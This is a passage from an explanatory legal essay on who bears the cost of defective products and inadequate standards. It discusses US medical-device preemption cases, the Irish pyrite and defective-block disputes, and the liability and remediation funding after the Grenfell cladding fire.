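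The Court agreed with the appeals court that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the old device was dangerous, the new one could be just as dangerous and still pass. The FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on an equivalence review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. The agency had not required Lohr's lead to take any particular form, so her claim about its design did not conflict with a federal requirement.

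The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a device that had gone through the full review. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and an emergency bypass. He and his wife Donna sued under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

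The Riegels lost by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on a particular device, because the maker must build it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. He also reasoned that the duties enforced by state injury law are requirements, since damages push a maker to change its product just as a regulation would. The Riegels' claims under New York law therefore added to the federal requirements, which the statute did not allow.

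Scalia also thought the result made sense. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half survived with it. A jury sees the injured patient, but the patients the device helped "are not represented in court".

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the clause to stop states such as California from running their own approval systems. She noted that members of Congress knew about the hundreds of Dalkon Shield lawsuits, but none suggested ending such claims, and the law gave patients no federal compensation to replace them. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even thorough regulation may miss problems that appear once a device is in use.

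Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with Ginsburg about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the words of the clause reached further than Congress had foreseen. He rejected the idea that Congress had weighed the interests of injured patients against those of future ones, which he called the Court's own policy argument. His position is persuasive, and it suggests that patients lost their claims somewhat by accident, through a clause that Congress had aimed at something else.

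### What a patient can still claim after *Riegel*

A claim survives only if the maker broke a federal rule, because a state that awards damages is then enforcing the same requirement, not adding one. For example, a patient can sue if the factory departed from the approved specification and the departure caused the injury. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and patients have sued over failures to report, with mixed results.

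A patient harmed by a device that was exactly what the FDA approved has no claim against the maker over the design, even with good evidence that a safer one was available. The FDA can order a repair, a replacement or a refund, but the Court noted in *Lohr* that the agency rarely if ever did so, and a refund does not replace lost wages. The patient's health insurer, if they have one, pays for treatment. The patient can sue the doctor if the doctor made a mistake, as Riegel's may have done, but many injuries involve no mistake by anyone.

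In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to ones already on the market and gave premarket approval to 32. Most devices are therefore open to lawsuits, and those protected by premarket approval are mainly ones whose failure can kill.

### The review, the test and the maker's knowledge

Under the two American decisions, patients have the strongest rights to sue over the devices that officials examined least. This makes some sense, because a jury should be able to judge a design that the FDA has not, but jurors hearing about a single injury may well judge a design worse than an agency that spent 1,200 hours reviewing it. However, the FDA pays no compensation when it is wrong, so injured patients bear the losses from its mistakes. English courts treat regulatory review as evidence rather than as a bar to claims, so Wilkes and the Pinnacle patients could argue that approval had missed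 something, though neither proved it.

In London, the definition of a defect mattered more than the certificates did. Comparing a device with other hips of the time works well when it fails 17 times as often as normal, but very badly when it might fail somewhat more often, because the claimants then need clean data on two groups over ten years. In many American states, patients can instead argue that a reasonable alternative design existed, and DePuy sold the same Pinnacle cup with a plastic lining. That argument depends less on registry data, but patients still have to persuade a jury that the alternative was safer overall.

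DePuy's 2002 technical guide told surgeons that the body's full response to metal particles was "currently unknown", and nobody in *Gee* suggested that the company had misled the regulators. This openness helped DePuy because a warning lowers the safety that people are entitled to expect. The American states relied on what the company learned later as evidence against DePuy. That evidence mattered little under English liability without fault, because the judge assessed expectations as of 2002. A patient who received a Pinnacle after the problems emerged might have done better to allege negligence, which depends on what the maker knew and did.

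## Who paid when building stone and blocks cracked Irish buildings?

Owners of cracked Irish buildings could show the damage without the statistics that hip patients needed, but they still had to find someone to pay for it. In Dublin, a builder paid to repair a youth centre and then sued its stone supplier. In Donegal and four other counties, the walls of thousands of homes are crumbling, and taxpayers are funding much of the rebuilding.

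### €25,000 worth of stone

James Elliott Construction built the Ballymun Central Youth Facility in Dublin in 2004 and 2005. The floors had to rest on 225 millimetres of compacted crushed stone of a grade called Clause 804, after a road-building specification. Irish Asphalt supplied the stone from its own quarry for €25,000 plus tax. After the building was finished, hairline cracks appeared and widened until the interior walls were unstable. The builder accepted responsibility to its client and repaired the centre at a direct cost of €1.55 million, 62 times the price of the stone.

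The Supreme Court of Ireland's *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd* (2014) explains the chemistry. The stone contained pyrite, an iron sulphide, in clusters of tiny crystals with a very large surface area. Moisture oxidises these crystals and produces sulphuric acid, which reacts with calcite in the stone to form gypsum. Gypsum takes up far more room than pyrite, so the stones split, the layer swells and the floor above rises, sometimes by 5 millimetres a year. Engineers call this pyrite heave. Most stone used under floors contains some pyrite but never causes trouble, because pyrite stays stable in hard rock with little clay.

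Irish Asphalt told the High Court that pyrite heave was an unproven theory. It blamed the engineers and the builder, arguing that badly compacted stone had let the floors sink. The trial took almost 60 days. *Judgment Delivered in Pyrite Case*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, reports that the two sides' experts agreed on nothing important. In May 2011 Mr Justice Peter Charleton concluded that the floors had risen because of pyrite. The stone was almost 3% pyrite by weight, when the usual share is below 1%.

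Irish Asphalt's terms of sale limited its liability to the cost of the stone. Charleton held that those terms were never part of the contract, and that enforcing them would have been unfair anyway. He also refused to blame the builder for not testing the stone, because the tests would have cost more than the stone. That is a good reason to leave the loss with the quarry, which could have spread the cost of testing over everything it sold.

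### Stone that failed its standard

A European standard, EN 13242:2002, covered the stone, and the Commission cited it in March 2003. One clause deals with total sulphur, which rises with the amount of pyrite. Tests on stone from under the youth centre found too much sulphur to meet the standard. The Supreme Court upheld that finding, according to The Irish Times' *‘Pyrite heave’ case referred to European Court of Justice*. Irish Asphalt had therefore not fully met the standard, so this is not purely a case of an inadequate standard. It is still relevant because the courts ruled on the limits of the presumption.

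The standard had weaknesses. Suppliers had to measure and declare sulphur only "when required", which depended on the stone's use and origin. A 2007 version added tests aimed at pyrite, and nobody disputed that the stone from 2004 would have failed them.

Irish Asphalt based much of its appeal on the test methods in the standard. It argued that only those tests, done at the time of production or supply, could prove a breach. This would exclude tests on stone from the finished building and leave only evidence that showed compliance. A&L Goodbody's *Pyrite case referred to CJEU* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that all claims, in contract or in injury law, "would be reduced to the question whether the product complied with the standard". Pyrite heave often takes 10 to 15 years to become visible, so most buyers would have discovered the damage long after the time when tests would have counted.

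In December 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the appeal under Irish law. The stone failed the requirement of merchantable quality, which is that goods be as fit for their usual purposes, and as durable, as a buyer can reasonably expect. The judges set aside a separate finding that the stone was unfit for a particular purpose, because the builder had not told the supplier of that purpose, but this did not change the result. Irish Asphalt also claimed that EU law overrode the Irish rules on sales. The judges could not rule that out, so they sent the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

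### What the EU Court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) contains three holdings that matter here.

First, a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, because the Commission controls the process and citation has legal effects. The EU Court can therefore interpret these standards. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* (Volpato, 2017) describes them as previously having a sort of immunity from judicial scrutiny. The 2024 judgment on public access to standards built on the holding that they are part of EU law.

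Second, the presumption of fitness for use, the construction law's version of the presumption of conformity, exists only to let products move freely between member states. This rule stopped Germany from adding its own tests for construction products.

Third, the presumption does not decide whether a seller has kept its contract, so an Irish judge need not presume that stone made to the standard is of merchantable quality. The standard's test methods and timing also do not bind a judge in a contract dispute, so the tests on stone from the finished building could count. The Court also held that Ireland did not have to notify the Commission of its merchantable-quality rule as a technical regulation, because the rule applies to sales of all goods.

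Germany's defeat seems a little less serious because buyers can still sue the seller if a CE-marked product ruins a building. But they can do so only after the damage is done, and only if they can afford it.

If the Ballymun stone had met the sulphur limit and the floors had risen anyway, the judge could still have found the stone unmerchantable on the Court's reasoning, and the builder would probably have won. No court had to decide that, because the stone did not meet the limit. The ruling also concerned a contract between two companies, under a construction directive that the EU has since replaced. The argument that the presumption serves only free movement seems to apply equally to injury claims, but the Court did not rule on them.

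### Winning was not the same as being paid

The two sides agreed damages of €2,659,114.05, including about €359,000 for a payment to the builder's client. In *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd*, Charleton (2011) noted that the builder had already spent about €2.4 million on lawyers and experts. The builder's side estimated that damages and costs would eventually total close to €6.3 million. A homeowner with a cracked floor could not have afforded to bring this case alone.

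The EU ruling did not help Irish Asphalt, and the Supreme Court dismissed its appeal. The builder then asked the High Court to appoint a liquidator to Irish Asphalt, alleging that it still owed more than €2.4 million from the 2011 judgment. O'Loughlin, in *Two High Court disputes between construction firms over pyrite and liquidation*, reports that Irish Asphalt opposed the petition and that mediation helped to settle it. Press reports gave no figure for the settlement, so the builder's final loss is unclear.

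The builder had also sued Irish Asphalt and its directors for deceit, alleging that they knew about the pyrite. It dropped that claim, accepted that it had no basis and contributed to the defendants' costs, according to The Irish Times' *Two cases against Irish Asphalt over pyrite settled out of court*. Irish Asphalt said that nobody had foreseen the problem, including quarries, builders, insurers and the government. That made no difference under a sales contract, because a seller can breach the merchantable quality term without being careless.

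A boys' school and another company sued James Elliott Construction over Irish Asphalt's stone, and the builder feared claims on some 14 more projects, according to the Irish Examiner's *Building firm sues Irish Asphalt for alleged deceit over product*. An owner can recover the loss from the builder, and the builder from the quarry, only if each firm can pay. Many Irish housebuilders went bust after the 2008 crash, so owners of houses with pyrite under the floors had often lost the one company they had a contract with.

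The government appointed a panel, which reported in 2012. According to Oireachtas (2017), an Irish parliamentary record, the panel learned of 74 estates that might have pyrite and wanted repairs only for homes with significant damage. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the panel recommended immediate work on the 850 worst homes, at a cost of about €50 million. The panel did not hold the state responsible, on the grounds that the building regulations had reflected the knowledge of the time and compared well with Britain's (Oireachtas, 2015). The minister talked of making the construction, quarrying and insurance industries pay through a levy (Oireachtas, 2012), but the repair scheme ended up running on public money.

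### Blocks that crumble, and a test for the wrong mineral

The other disaster concerns concrete blocks in house walls, mostly in Donegal in the north-west. Cracks spread across the outside walls, the render falls off, and in the worst-affected homes an owner can crumble a block by hand.

The European standard for such blocks, EN 771-3, deals mainly with measurable properties such as size, density and strength. A separate standard for concrete aggregates, EN 12620, covers the chemistry of the stone inside them. It limits total sulphur to 1% by weight for ordinary stone, but to 0.1% if the stone is known to contain pyrrhotite, an iron sulphide that reacts faster than pyrite. A quarry that never looked for pyrrhotite could therefore apply the 1% limit even if its stone contained it. Many of the damaged homes are older than EN 12620, so their blocks came under earlier Irish standards.

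In 2017 a government expert panel blamed mica for the damage in Donegal and pyrite for similar damage in Mayo. Loose flakes of muscovite mica soak up water and weaken the bond between cement and stone, leaving the block vulnerable to frost. In 2018 the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), the state's standards body, published IS 465, a protocol for damaged homes. An engineer inspects the cracks, a laboratory tests cores drilled from the blocks for mica and pyrite, and the results guide the choice of repair. Repairs range from replacing the outer layer of some walls to demolishing the house and rebuilding it on the old foundations.

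In 2023 Andreas Leemann of Empa, a Swiss materials institute, and colleagues published an analysis of blocks from a small number of Donegal houses. They concluded that the main problem was pyrrhotite rather than mica. As pyrrhotite oxidises, it releases sulphate, which attacks the cement from within. Mica could also make the concrete more porous.

The difference affects which repair an owner should choose. If frost and damp do the damage, replacing the outer layer of a wall may be enough. If the blocks are reacting internally, the inner layer and the concrete in the foundations may also fail, and an owner could move back into a house that starts to crack again. The evidence came from few houses, so it cannot show that every damaged home has the same problem. But it cast doubt on IS 465 itself, and NSAI's review of the protocol had to cover pyrrhotite and sulphate attack.

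IS 465 is an unusual standard because it determines how much help the victims of a defective product receive. A mistake in it could leave them with the wrong repair and a grant too small for the right one.

### The grant scheme

The state opened its first grant scheme in 2020, for Donegal and Mayo. It covered 90% of the cost up to a limit, and owners had to arrange and pay for laboratory tests first. After large protests, a second scheme replaced it in 2023. It covers 100% of eligible costs up to €420,000 per home, a cap the government raised to €462,000 in October 2024. The Department of Housing's *Ministerial Guidance Note* explains how owners whose grants were decided before that increase can apply for more. The second scheme did not pay for new foundations when it opened, which became contentious once researchers suspected that the concrete below ground was defective.

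The application figures in this table come from gov.ie's *Statistics for Defective Concrete Block Scheme to the end of April 2026* (2026). The figures on progress and the 2021 estimate come from The Irish Times' *Over 3,000 applications have been made to defective housing construction block scheme* (2026).

| | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, both schemes | 3,431 | 30 April 2026 |
| Of these, from Donegal | 2,622 | 30 April 2026 |
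| Of these, from Mayo | 499 | 30 April 2026 |
| Owners who had notified a start of work | 1,109 | February 2026 |
| Homes repaired | 393 | End of 2025 |
| Paid to the five county councils | About €264 million | 4 February 2026 |
| First cost estimate | €2.2 billion | 2021 |

*Scale of defective concrete crisis 'profoundly underestimated', Dáil hears* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the government's estimate had risen to €3.6 billion by June 2026. Even at the maximum grant, that sum would pay for about 7,800 homes, so the government evidently expects far more applicants than it has. It may get them, since Gilbart's *Council asserts 'significant progress' in Limerick defective block scheme* (2026) reports that research found up to 2,500 affected homes in Limerick, where just over 158 owners had registered.

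Industry pays part of the bill through a 5% levy that the state has charged on poured concrete and concrete blocks since September 2023. Ministers first planned a 10% levy, which they expected to raise about €80 million a year. At half that yield, the levy would take 90 years to raise €3.6 billion. The levy falls on every producer, including those that never sold a bad block, and producers can pass it on to people buying new homes. Taxpayers pay nearly all the remaining cost within the cap.

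Owners pay any costs above the cap or outside the scheme, and they live in damaged houses for years. But a family in Donegal with a full grant has done better than most of the English hip patients, and it did not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### The lawsuits

More than 2,500 Donegal homeowners want more than the grant and are suing in the High Court for full compensation. The defendants include a block maker, Donegal County Council and NSAI. The claim against NSAI faces a separate difficulty because a standards body may owe no legal duty to people it never dealt with. No court had ruled on the main claims by early December 2026.

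Much of the dispute so far has been about how to test rock from Gransha Quarry (Doherty, 2026, *Donegal couple awarded legal costs in major defective blocks case*). NSAI wanted to separate the rock types and test each one before crushing the samples. Experts for Liam Ó'Dochartaigh and Gráinne Bean Uí Dhochartaigh, a Malin Head couple with one of the lead cases, wanted to measure the total sulphur in each sample because they feared that removing material first would spoil the result.

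The dispute lasted about 18 months. In July 2026 a judge gave the experts a "last chance" to settle it, and in August they met in Copenhagen and agreed on a way to do both sets of tests. NSAI then dropped its application. The homeowners' barrister told the court that NSAI's expert had accepted that his method was not practicable, according to Highland Radio's *Defective Blocks Ireland welcomes new development in high court litigation* (2026), which is largely a campaign group's press release. NSAI's barrister disputed this.

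On 20 November Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy awarded the couple their costs of opposing the application. He acknowledged that it had helped to clarify the dispute, but saw "a real question" over whether NSAI had been justified in bringing it. Charles Ward, a Donegal member of parliament whose party campaigns for full redress, estimated that the bill for taxpayers could be up to €1 million and asked the government for the real figure, according to Highland Radio's *NSAI faces questions over €1m legal battle with Donegal defective concrete families* (2026).

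The sulphur tests could also show whether Donegal's suppliers met the standard, at least for blocks made under EN 12620. If the quarry's rock was over the limit, the suppliers broke the standard, as Irish Asphalt did, and the homeowners can ask why nobody checked. If the rock was under the limit and the blocks crumbled anyway, the standard was inadequate, and the suppliers will have a much stronger case that they followed the rules.

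Most homeowners can't sue for breach of contract as the builder in Ballymun did, because they bought a house rather than blocks and have no contract with the quarry. A company facing thousands of claims for whole houses may also be unable to pay them. That makes NSAI and the council important defendants, but both spend public money, so if the homeowners win against them, taxpayers will probably pay that bill too.

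## Who paid when cladding sold as compliant proved dangerous?

A single fire exposed the danger of cladding in Britain, whereas the Irish defects had emerged over years. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and reached the roof about 20 minutes later, killing 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, over plastic foam insulation. Polyethylene burns readily, yet the companies selling the panels and insulation had supplied documents suggesting that they were suitable for tall buildings.

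Inspectors then found dangerous walls all over the country. By autumn 2026 the government was monitoring 4,732 blocks in England with unsafe cladding, according to the housing journalist Apps (2026), in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*

### A small test and a large one

English building regulations required outside walls to adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. This was a broad aim, much like an essential requirement in EU law. Government guidance called Approved Document B explained how to achieve it. Builders did not have to follow the guidance, but under the Building Act 1984 they could use compliance with it as evidence against liability.

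When Grenfell Tower was refurbished, the guidance offered two main routes to compliance for blocks over 18 metres. The first set requirements for each material separately. The outer surface had to reach the British Class 0 rating or a European class that the guidance treated as equivalent. Class 0 was based mainly on two laboratory tests of small samples, one measuring how far flame spread across the surface and the other how much heat the sample added to a fire. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", a much stricter requirement.

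The second route tested a whole wall. Under the standard BS 8414, a laboratory builds a section of wall more than 8 metres high, with a second face at a right angle, and burns a stack of timber in an opening at the bottom to imitate flames coming out of a window. BR 135, a guide from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, sets the pass mark. The wall fails if the temperature outside it, 5 metres above the opening, rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds in the first 15 minutes of the timed test.

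A small test of a metal-faced panel mostly measures the metal. In a real fire the aluminium can melt or come away, and the polyethylene behind it then burns. After Grenfell, the government had BRE run the large test on several kinds of wall. The wall with polyethylene-cored panels and foam insulation failed so badly that the laboratory stopped the test in under nine minutes. A wall with the same type of insulation passed when its panels had a core that barely burned, so the large test could detect the danger that Class 0 missed.

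### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, found that the government had known about the weakness of Class 0 for years. In 2001 a polyethylene-cored panel with a Class 0 rating burned violently in a large-scale test that the government had commissioned. The government did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. The Inquiry also found that the guidance was badly worded, which led designers to treat following it as equivalent to complying with the law.

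The large-scale test had faults too. Its results could not show a fire engineer whether residents of a particular building could safely stay in their flats during a fire, the usual advice in tall blocks. The Inquiry recommended new test methods to provide that information. Research for British insurers in 2018 had also criticised the test for burning only timber, because fires in modern flats also involve plastics, which make the flames longer and hotter.

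The report was harsher about the makers, accusing them of "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes" and mislead the market. Arconic, which made the panels, sold them flat for riveting or folded into trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. The cassettes did far worse in fire tests in 2004, but the Inquiry found that Arconic kept those results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which in 2008 issued a certificate covering the product.

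Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed a BS 8414 test in early 2014 and passed a second that May. The wall in the second test contained fire-resisting boards next to the temperature sensors. The test report did not mention them, and the Inquiry found that BRE staff had been complicit. Kingspan, which supplied a small amount of the tower's insulation, had relied for years on one 2005 test of a wall unlike those its customers were building, even after changing the product.

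Arconic has denied selling an unsafe product or misleading anyone. Kingspan admitted serious past failings but said the Inquiry had not found that they caused the disaster.

### Bad standard or bad conduct?

On the Inquiry's account, the cassettes at Grenfell are mainly a case of misconduct. Their test results were too poor to qualify by either route, and a buyer who had seen those results would have known it. The riveted version better illustrates an inadequate standard. It had the same polyethylene core, but it had once achieved a European class good enough for the outer surface of a tower, and an honest maker could have shown a buyer that result.

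Arguably, the guidance did prohibit these panels. After the fire, ministers said the core counted as "filler material", which the guidance required to be of limited combustibility, though most of the industry had not read the clause that way. If ministers were right, the rule was adequate but so unclear that the industry widely broke it without noticing.

Celotex's test is harder to blame on either the company or the standard alone. Celotex cheated by adding hidden boards, which no wording of a standard can prevent. But the rules also let the company that paid for a test design the wall, try again after a failure and leave the failure unpublished, and a committee could have changed those rules. The certifiers made things worse. The Inquiry criticised the BBA for weak checks and for depending on the goodwill of the manufacturers who paid it.

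About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled civil claims in 2023, reportedly for around £150 million in total. The defendants included the three product makers and the local council. Because the claims were settled, no court decided how much of the loss came from the products, the building work or the guidance. According to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*, police were still investigating 19 companies and organisations and 58 individuals in 2024, and expected no charges before late 2026.

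### Five towers in Gosport

The first English judgment on cladding after Grenfell concerned a different product from the one used there, and nobody had been hurt. Between 2005 and 2008 the contractor Mulalley refurbished five towers in Gosport and covered them with StoTherm Classic, a system of polystyrene insulation boards under render. Martlet Homes, the social landlord that owned the towers, investigated them after Grenfell and found fire safety defects, according to Keating Chambers' *Martlet Homes Limited v Mulalley & Co. Limited* (2022). Martlet paid for a waking watch (round-the-clock fire patrols) and replaced the whole system. It then sued Mulalley for about £8 million, according to Construction Law Reporter's *Martlet Homes Ltd v Mulalley & Co Ltd*.

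Mulalley admitted some bad workmanship, including badly fixed fire barriers, but said this justified only repairs. It argued that Martlet had stripped the towers because Grenfell had changed attitudes to combustible insulation, and that a contractor who built in 2005 should not have to pay for a change that came in 2017. This objection was reasonable and similar to the one that helped DePuy in the hip litigation.

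Martlet therefore added a second claim, that Mulalley should not have chosen the system. Mulalley relied on a 1995 BBA certificate. It could also point out that builders commonly specified the system at the time, as RICS, the surveyors' professional body, notes.

Judge Stephen Davies rejected both defences in July 2022. By the time of the contract, the 2003 edition of BR 135 had set performance criteria for walls tested under BS 8414. There was no evidence that StoTherm Classic had met them, and HK Legal's *Construction Law Update* (2022) reports the judge's view that without such evidence Mulalley should not have used it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Martlet Homes Limited v Mulalley and Co Limited* notes that the certificate, which was eight years older than the criteria, neither showed nor purported to show compliance with them. According to BCLP's *Cladding and fire safety*, a competent designer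 would have known about the newer guide and not treated the certificate as a "passport" to compliance. Mulalley also could not escape liability by proving that other firms had been just as negligent, which is close to what Judge Learned Hand said about tugs without radios.

If Martlet had proved only bad workmanship, it would have recovered from Mulalley the cost of a more limited repair. Because the system itself was wrong for the building, Martlet could recover the cost of full replacement, and Building Law Monthly's *Cladding, specification breaches and waking watch* adds that it could also recover the cost of the patrols. Casemine's automated summary, *Martlet Homes Ltd v Mulalley & Co Ltd*, lists the judge's deductions for the costs of delay during the Covid pandemic and the pay of an unnecessary second fire marshal.

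*Martlet* is good authority against a builder who relies on an outdated certificate. It is much weaker authority on inadequate standards, because the builder could not show that the wall had met the current standard. A contractor in 2015 who chose a wall identical to one with a BR 135 pass, without knowing that the maker had rigged the test, would have a far better defence to a negligence claim. The contract might still make the contractor responsible for the result regardless of care.

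### The builder turns to the supplier

Mulalley had also installed a StoTherm Classic system on Parkside Court, a tower in Chelmsford, under a 2006 contract. In December 2022 it settled with the landlord, agreeing to replace the cladding and pay certain sums. This time it tried to pass the cost on to Sto Ltd, the British company that had supplied the system. The claim depended on the Building Safety Act 2022.

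Section 149 of the Act lets people with an interest in a home sue the maker or supplier of a cladding product that has made the home unfit to live in. The claimant must show that the product broke a legal requirement for such products, that the defendant marketed it with misleading statements, or that it was inherently defective. The last option matters when a standard is inadequate, because a product can be inherently defective without breaking any rule. The time limit for past work is 30 years. Such claims may previously have been impossible or very difficult, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Navigating building and fire safety claims*. Mulalley did not own Parkside Court, but it could argue that Sto was liable to the owner for the same damage and so should share the cost.

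Sto Ltd went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2025. The Act also lets a court make a building liability order, which extends one company's liability to others in its group, and Mulalley obtained one against Sto's German parent. The parent took no part in the case, so Mulalley won by default and the judge decided only the amount (Pepperall, 2026, *Mulalley & Co. Ltd v. Sto Ltd*).

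| Step in the calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total cost that the court accepted | £3,431,634 |
| Part due to the defective Sto system | £2,025,500 |
| Share for Sto's parent to pay | 87.5% |
| Judgment | £1,772,312 |

Pepperall thought the work was needed mainly because Sto had sold an inherently defective product. He set Sto's share above the 67% to 80% that an architect might typically pay for a design fault. Keating Chambers' *Mulalley & Co. Ltd v Sto Ltd* (2026) describes the judgment as the first reported one to divide the cost between a cladding supplier and a design-and-build contractor.

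The case improves a builder's legal position in principle. But the judge had to accept the allegations about Sto's product and its marketing because nobody contested them, so a supplier that defends itself may do better. The parent had also ignored an earlier order to pay £1.2 million, and if it keeps refusing to pay, Mulalley will have to pursue it in Germany. Even if Mulalley collects the full award, the amount before interest and legal costs is only about 52% of what it spent.

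### The flat owners' bills before 2022

Most people who own a flat in England have a long lease, while a freeholder owns the building. The freeholder has to keep the structure safe and can normally pass the cost to the leaseholders through a service charge. After Grenfell, leaseholders could therefore have to pay to remove cladding they had never chosen. In 2018 a tribunal held that the leaseholders of Citiscape, a block in Croydon, had to pay. The developer, Barratt, then offered to cover the work but denied any legal duty to do so. Leaseholders elsewhere depended on similar goodwill or on government grants.

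Many flat owners also paid for fire patrols and higher insurance premiums while they waited, and could not sell because lenders would not accept their flats as security. Suing was rarely practical because they had no contract with the builder, and the usual six-year time limit had often passed before anyone checked behind the panels.

In 2021 the government offered grants for blocks taller than 18 metres and proposed loans for those between 11 and 18 metres, under which leaseholders would pay no more than £50 a month for cladding work. Macfarlanes' *The cost of remedying defective cladding* noted that the plan did not mention other faults, such as missing fire barriers, so leaseholders would probably have to pay for those.

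### What the Building Safety Act changed

Since June 2022, under the Building Safety Act 2022, leaseholders with a qualifying lease in a block at least 11 metres or five storeys high have owed nothing for removing unsafe cladding. Broadly, a lease qualifies if the flat was its owner's main home on 14 February 2022, or if the owner had no more than three properties in the UK. For other historical fire defects, the landlord must pay if it was responsible for the defect, is linked to the developer, or is above a certain level of wealth. Otherwise, qualifying leaseholders can still have to pay, usually up to £10,000, or £15,000 in London, though those with the cheapest flats pay nothing. Someone who rented out four flats in February 2022 may have little of this protection.

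The Act also lengthened the time limit for suing over homes unfit to live in. The limit is now 30 years for work finished before the Act took effect. Tribunals can order a landlord to repair a building, and can order developers and associated companies to contribute to the cost.

Ministers got housebuilders to pay mostly by threatening to stop them from building unless they signed a contract to fix life-threatening fire defects in blocks they had developed over the previous 30 years. MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), a monthly release from the housing ministry, counts 53 signatories and 2,621 blocks that need work, at an estimated cost of £4.3 billion. By July 2026, only 23% of these blocks were finished, and 37% had no work started and no plan for it. MHCLG's *Developer remediation contract data release 30 April 2026* (2026) leaves out one developer that has gone into administration.

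Developers that signed agreed to pay even where a court might not have found them liable. This avoided years of argument over who had chosen each panel, at least between developers and residents. A firm that had followed the guidance of its day could fairly call this harsh, but it had sold the homes at a profit, and the leaseholders had only bought them.

Product makers did not make a similar deal. Late amendments to the Act proposed orders to make them contribute, as RICS's *Late changes proposed to Building Safety Bill* describes. As of May 2026, they had made no direct payments towards repairs, according to the Fire Industry Association's *Government's Proposed Remediation Bill Confirmed in The King's Speech*.

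### Who carries the £15 billion

MHCLG's March 2025 estimates of the cost of fixing the outside walls of English residential blocks over 11 metres include work already done.

| Who pays | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government programmes | £6.7bn | £8.9bn | £15.2bn |
| Developers, social landlords and others | £5.2bn | £6.1bn | £7.4bn |
| Total | £11.8bn | £15.1bn | £22.7bn |
| Government programmes' share | 56% | 59% | 67% |

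The government expected to have £9.2 billion for its share of the cost: £5.2 billion from general taxation, £0.7 billion in refunds from developers and £3.4 billion from a new Building Safety Levy. That would cover the central estimate but fall £6 billion short of the high estimate. MHCLG plans to adjust the levy target to match spending, so the levy may have to rise if the work costs more.

Developers of new homes have paid the levy since 1 October 2026, with a half rate for some schemes on previously developed land, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026). Like the Irish levy on concrete, it also charges firms that never sold anything dangerous, though developers may recover some of it by offering less for land. The levy began more than nine years after the fire, so the state had to use other funds until then.

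Some of the private share comes from people with little connection to the cladding. In July 2026, social landlords were paying for the work on 742 blocks themselves, using money that could otherwise have maintained their tenants' homes. The totals cover only work on outside walls, leaving out fire patrols, higher insurance premiums, internal fire defects and the cost of being unable to move. Blocks under 11 metres had no government fund until August 2026, when owners could apply if an assessment had found a serious fire risk.

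The Irish grant scheme pays homeowners up to a cap, whereas the English one assigns responsibility for each building to a fund, developer or landlord. The English approach takes effort, but it has drawn far more money from the industry. Taxpayers' £5.2 billion is about a third of the central cost estimate.

### New rules for construction products

The Grenfell panels exposed a gap in British product law that existed regardless of how good any standard was. The law applied only to construction products with an official standard or a technical assessment, and polyethylene-cored panels had neither, according to the government's *Construction products regulatory framework factsheet*. It imposed no general duty to make products outside those categories safe. GS1 UK's *Government publishes Construction Products Reform White Paper* reports government research that found only about 37% of construction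 products are regulated.

MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (February 2026) sets out the government's reforms. In it, the government accepts that the old framework was "originally designed to reduce technical trade barriers" (quoted in Mills & Reeve, *Construction products regulatory reforms*, 2026). The European Court of Justice had described the purpose of the presumption for construction products in much the same way in the Irish pyrite case. The proposals include penalties for testing and certification bodies that fail to act in the public interest.

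Gowling WLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper published* explains that a general safety requirement would make manufacturers of products outside the existing rules assess the risks of intended and reasonably foreseeable use, and control them before sale. This would bring panels like those at Grenfell under a duty similar to the one machine makers already have. The requirement alone would not fix a poor fire test, because a manufacturer could still rely on the test in its risk assessment.

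None of this was in force by late 2026. MHCLG's *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026) closed in May, and the ministry aimed to introduce regulations by the end of the year and apply them from late 2027. After the consultation closed, *Grenfell white paper construction products reform consultation*, by the building inspection company SOCOTEC, described an industry still waiting for details.

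### Why the courts could not settle the bill

Apps cites an estimate that more than 100 cases worth £1.2 billion are moving through the London courts, and says lawyers are arguing over many hundreds more out of court. The court cases amount to about 8% of the central estimate for repairs. The figure is low partly because firms have gone bust and documents have disappeared, including the specification that Sto would have supplied for Parkside Court. A landlord also needs money for experts and repairs long before any judgment. Martlet won its case 14 years after its towers were finished in 2008.

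Bigger liabilities can also make compensation harder to collect. Law360's *Building Safety Act Raises Construction Biz Insolvency Risk* quotes lawyers who say that claims under the Act over old buildings make construction companies more likely to fail, and a failed company pays very little.

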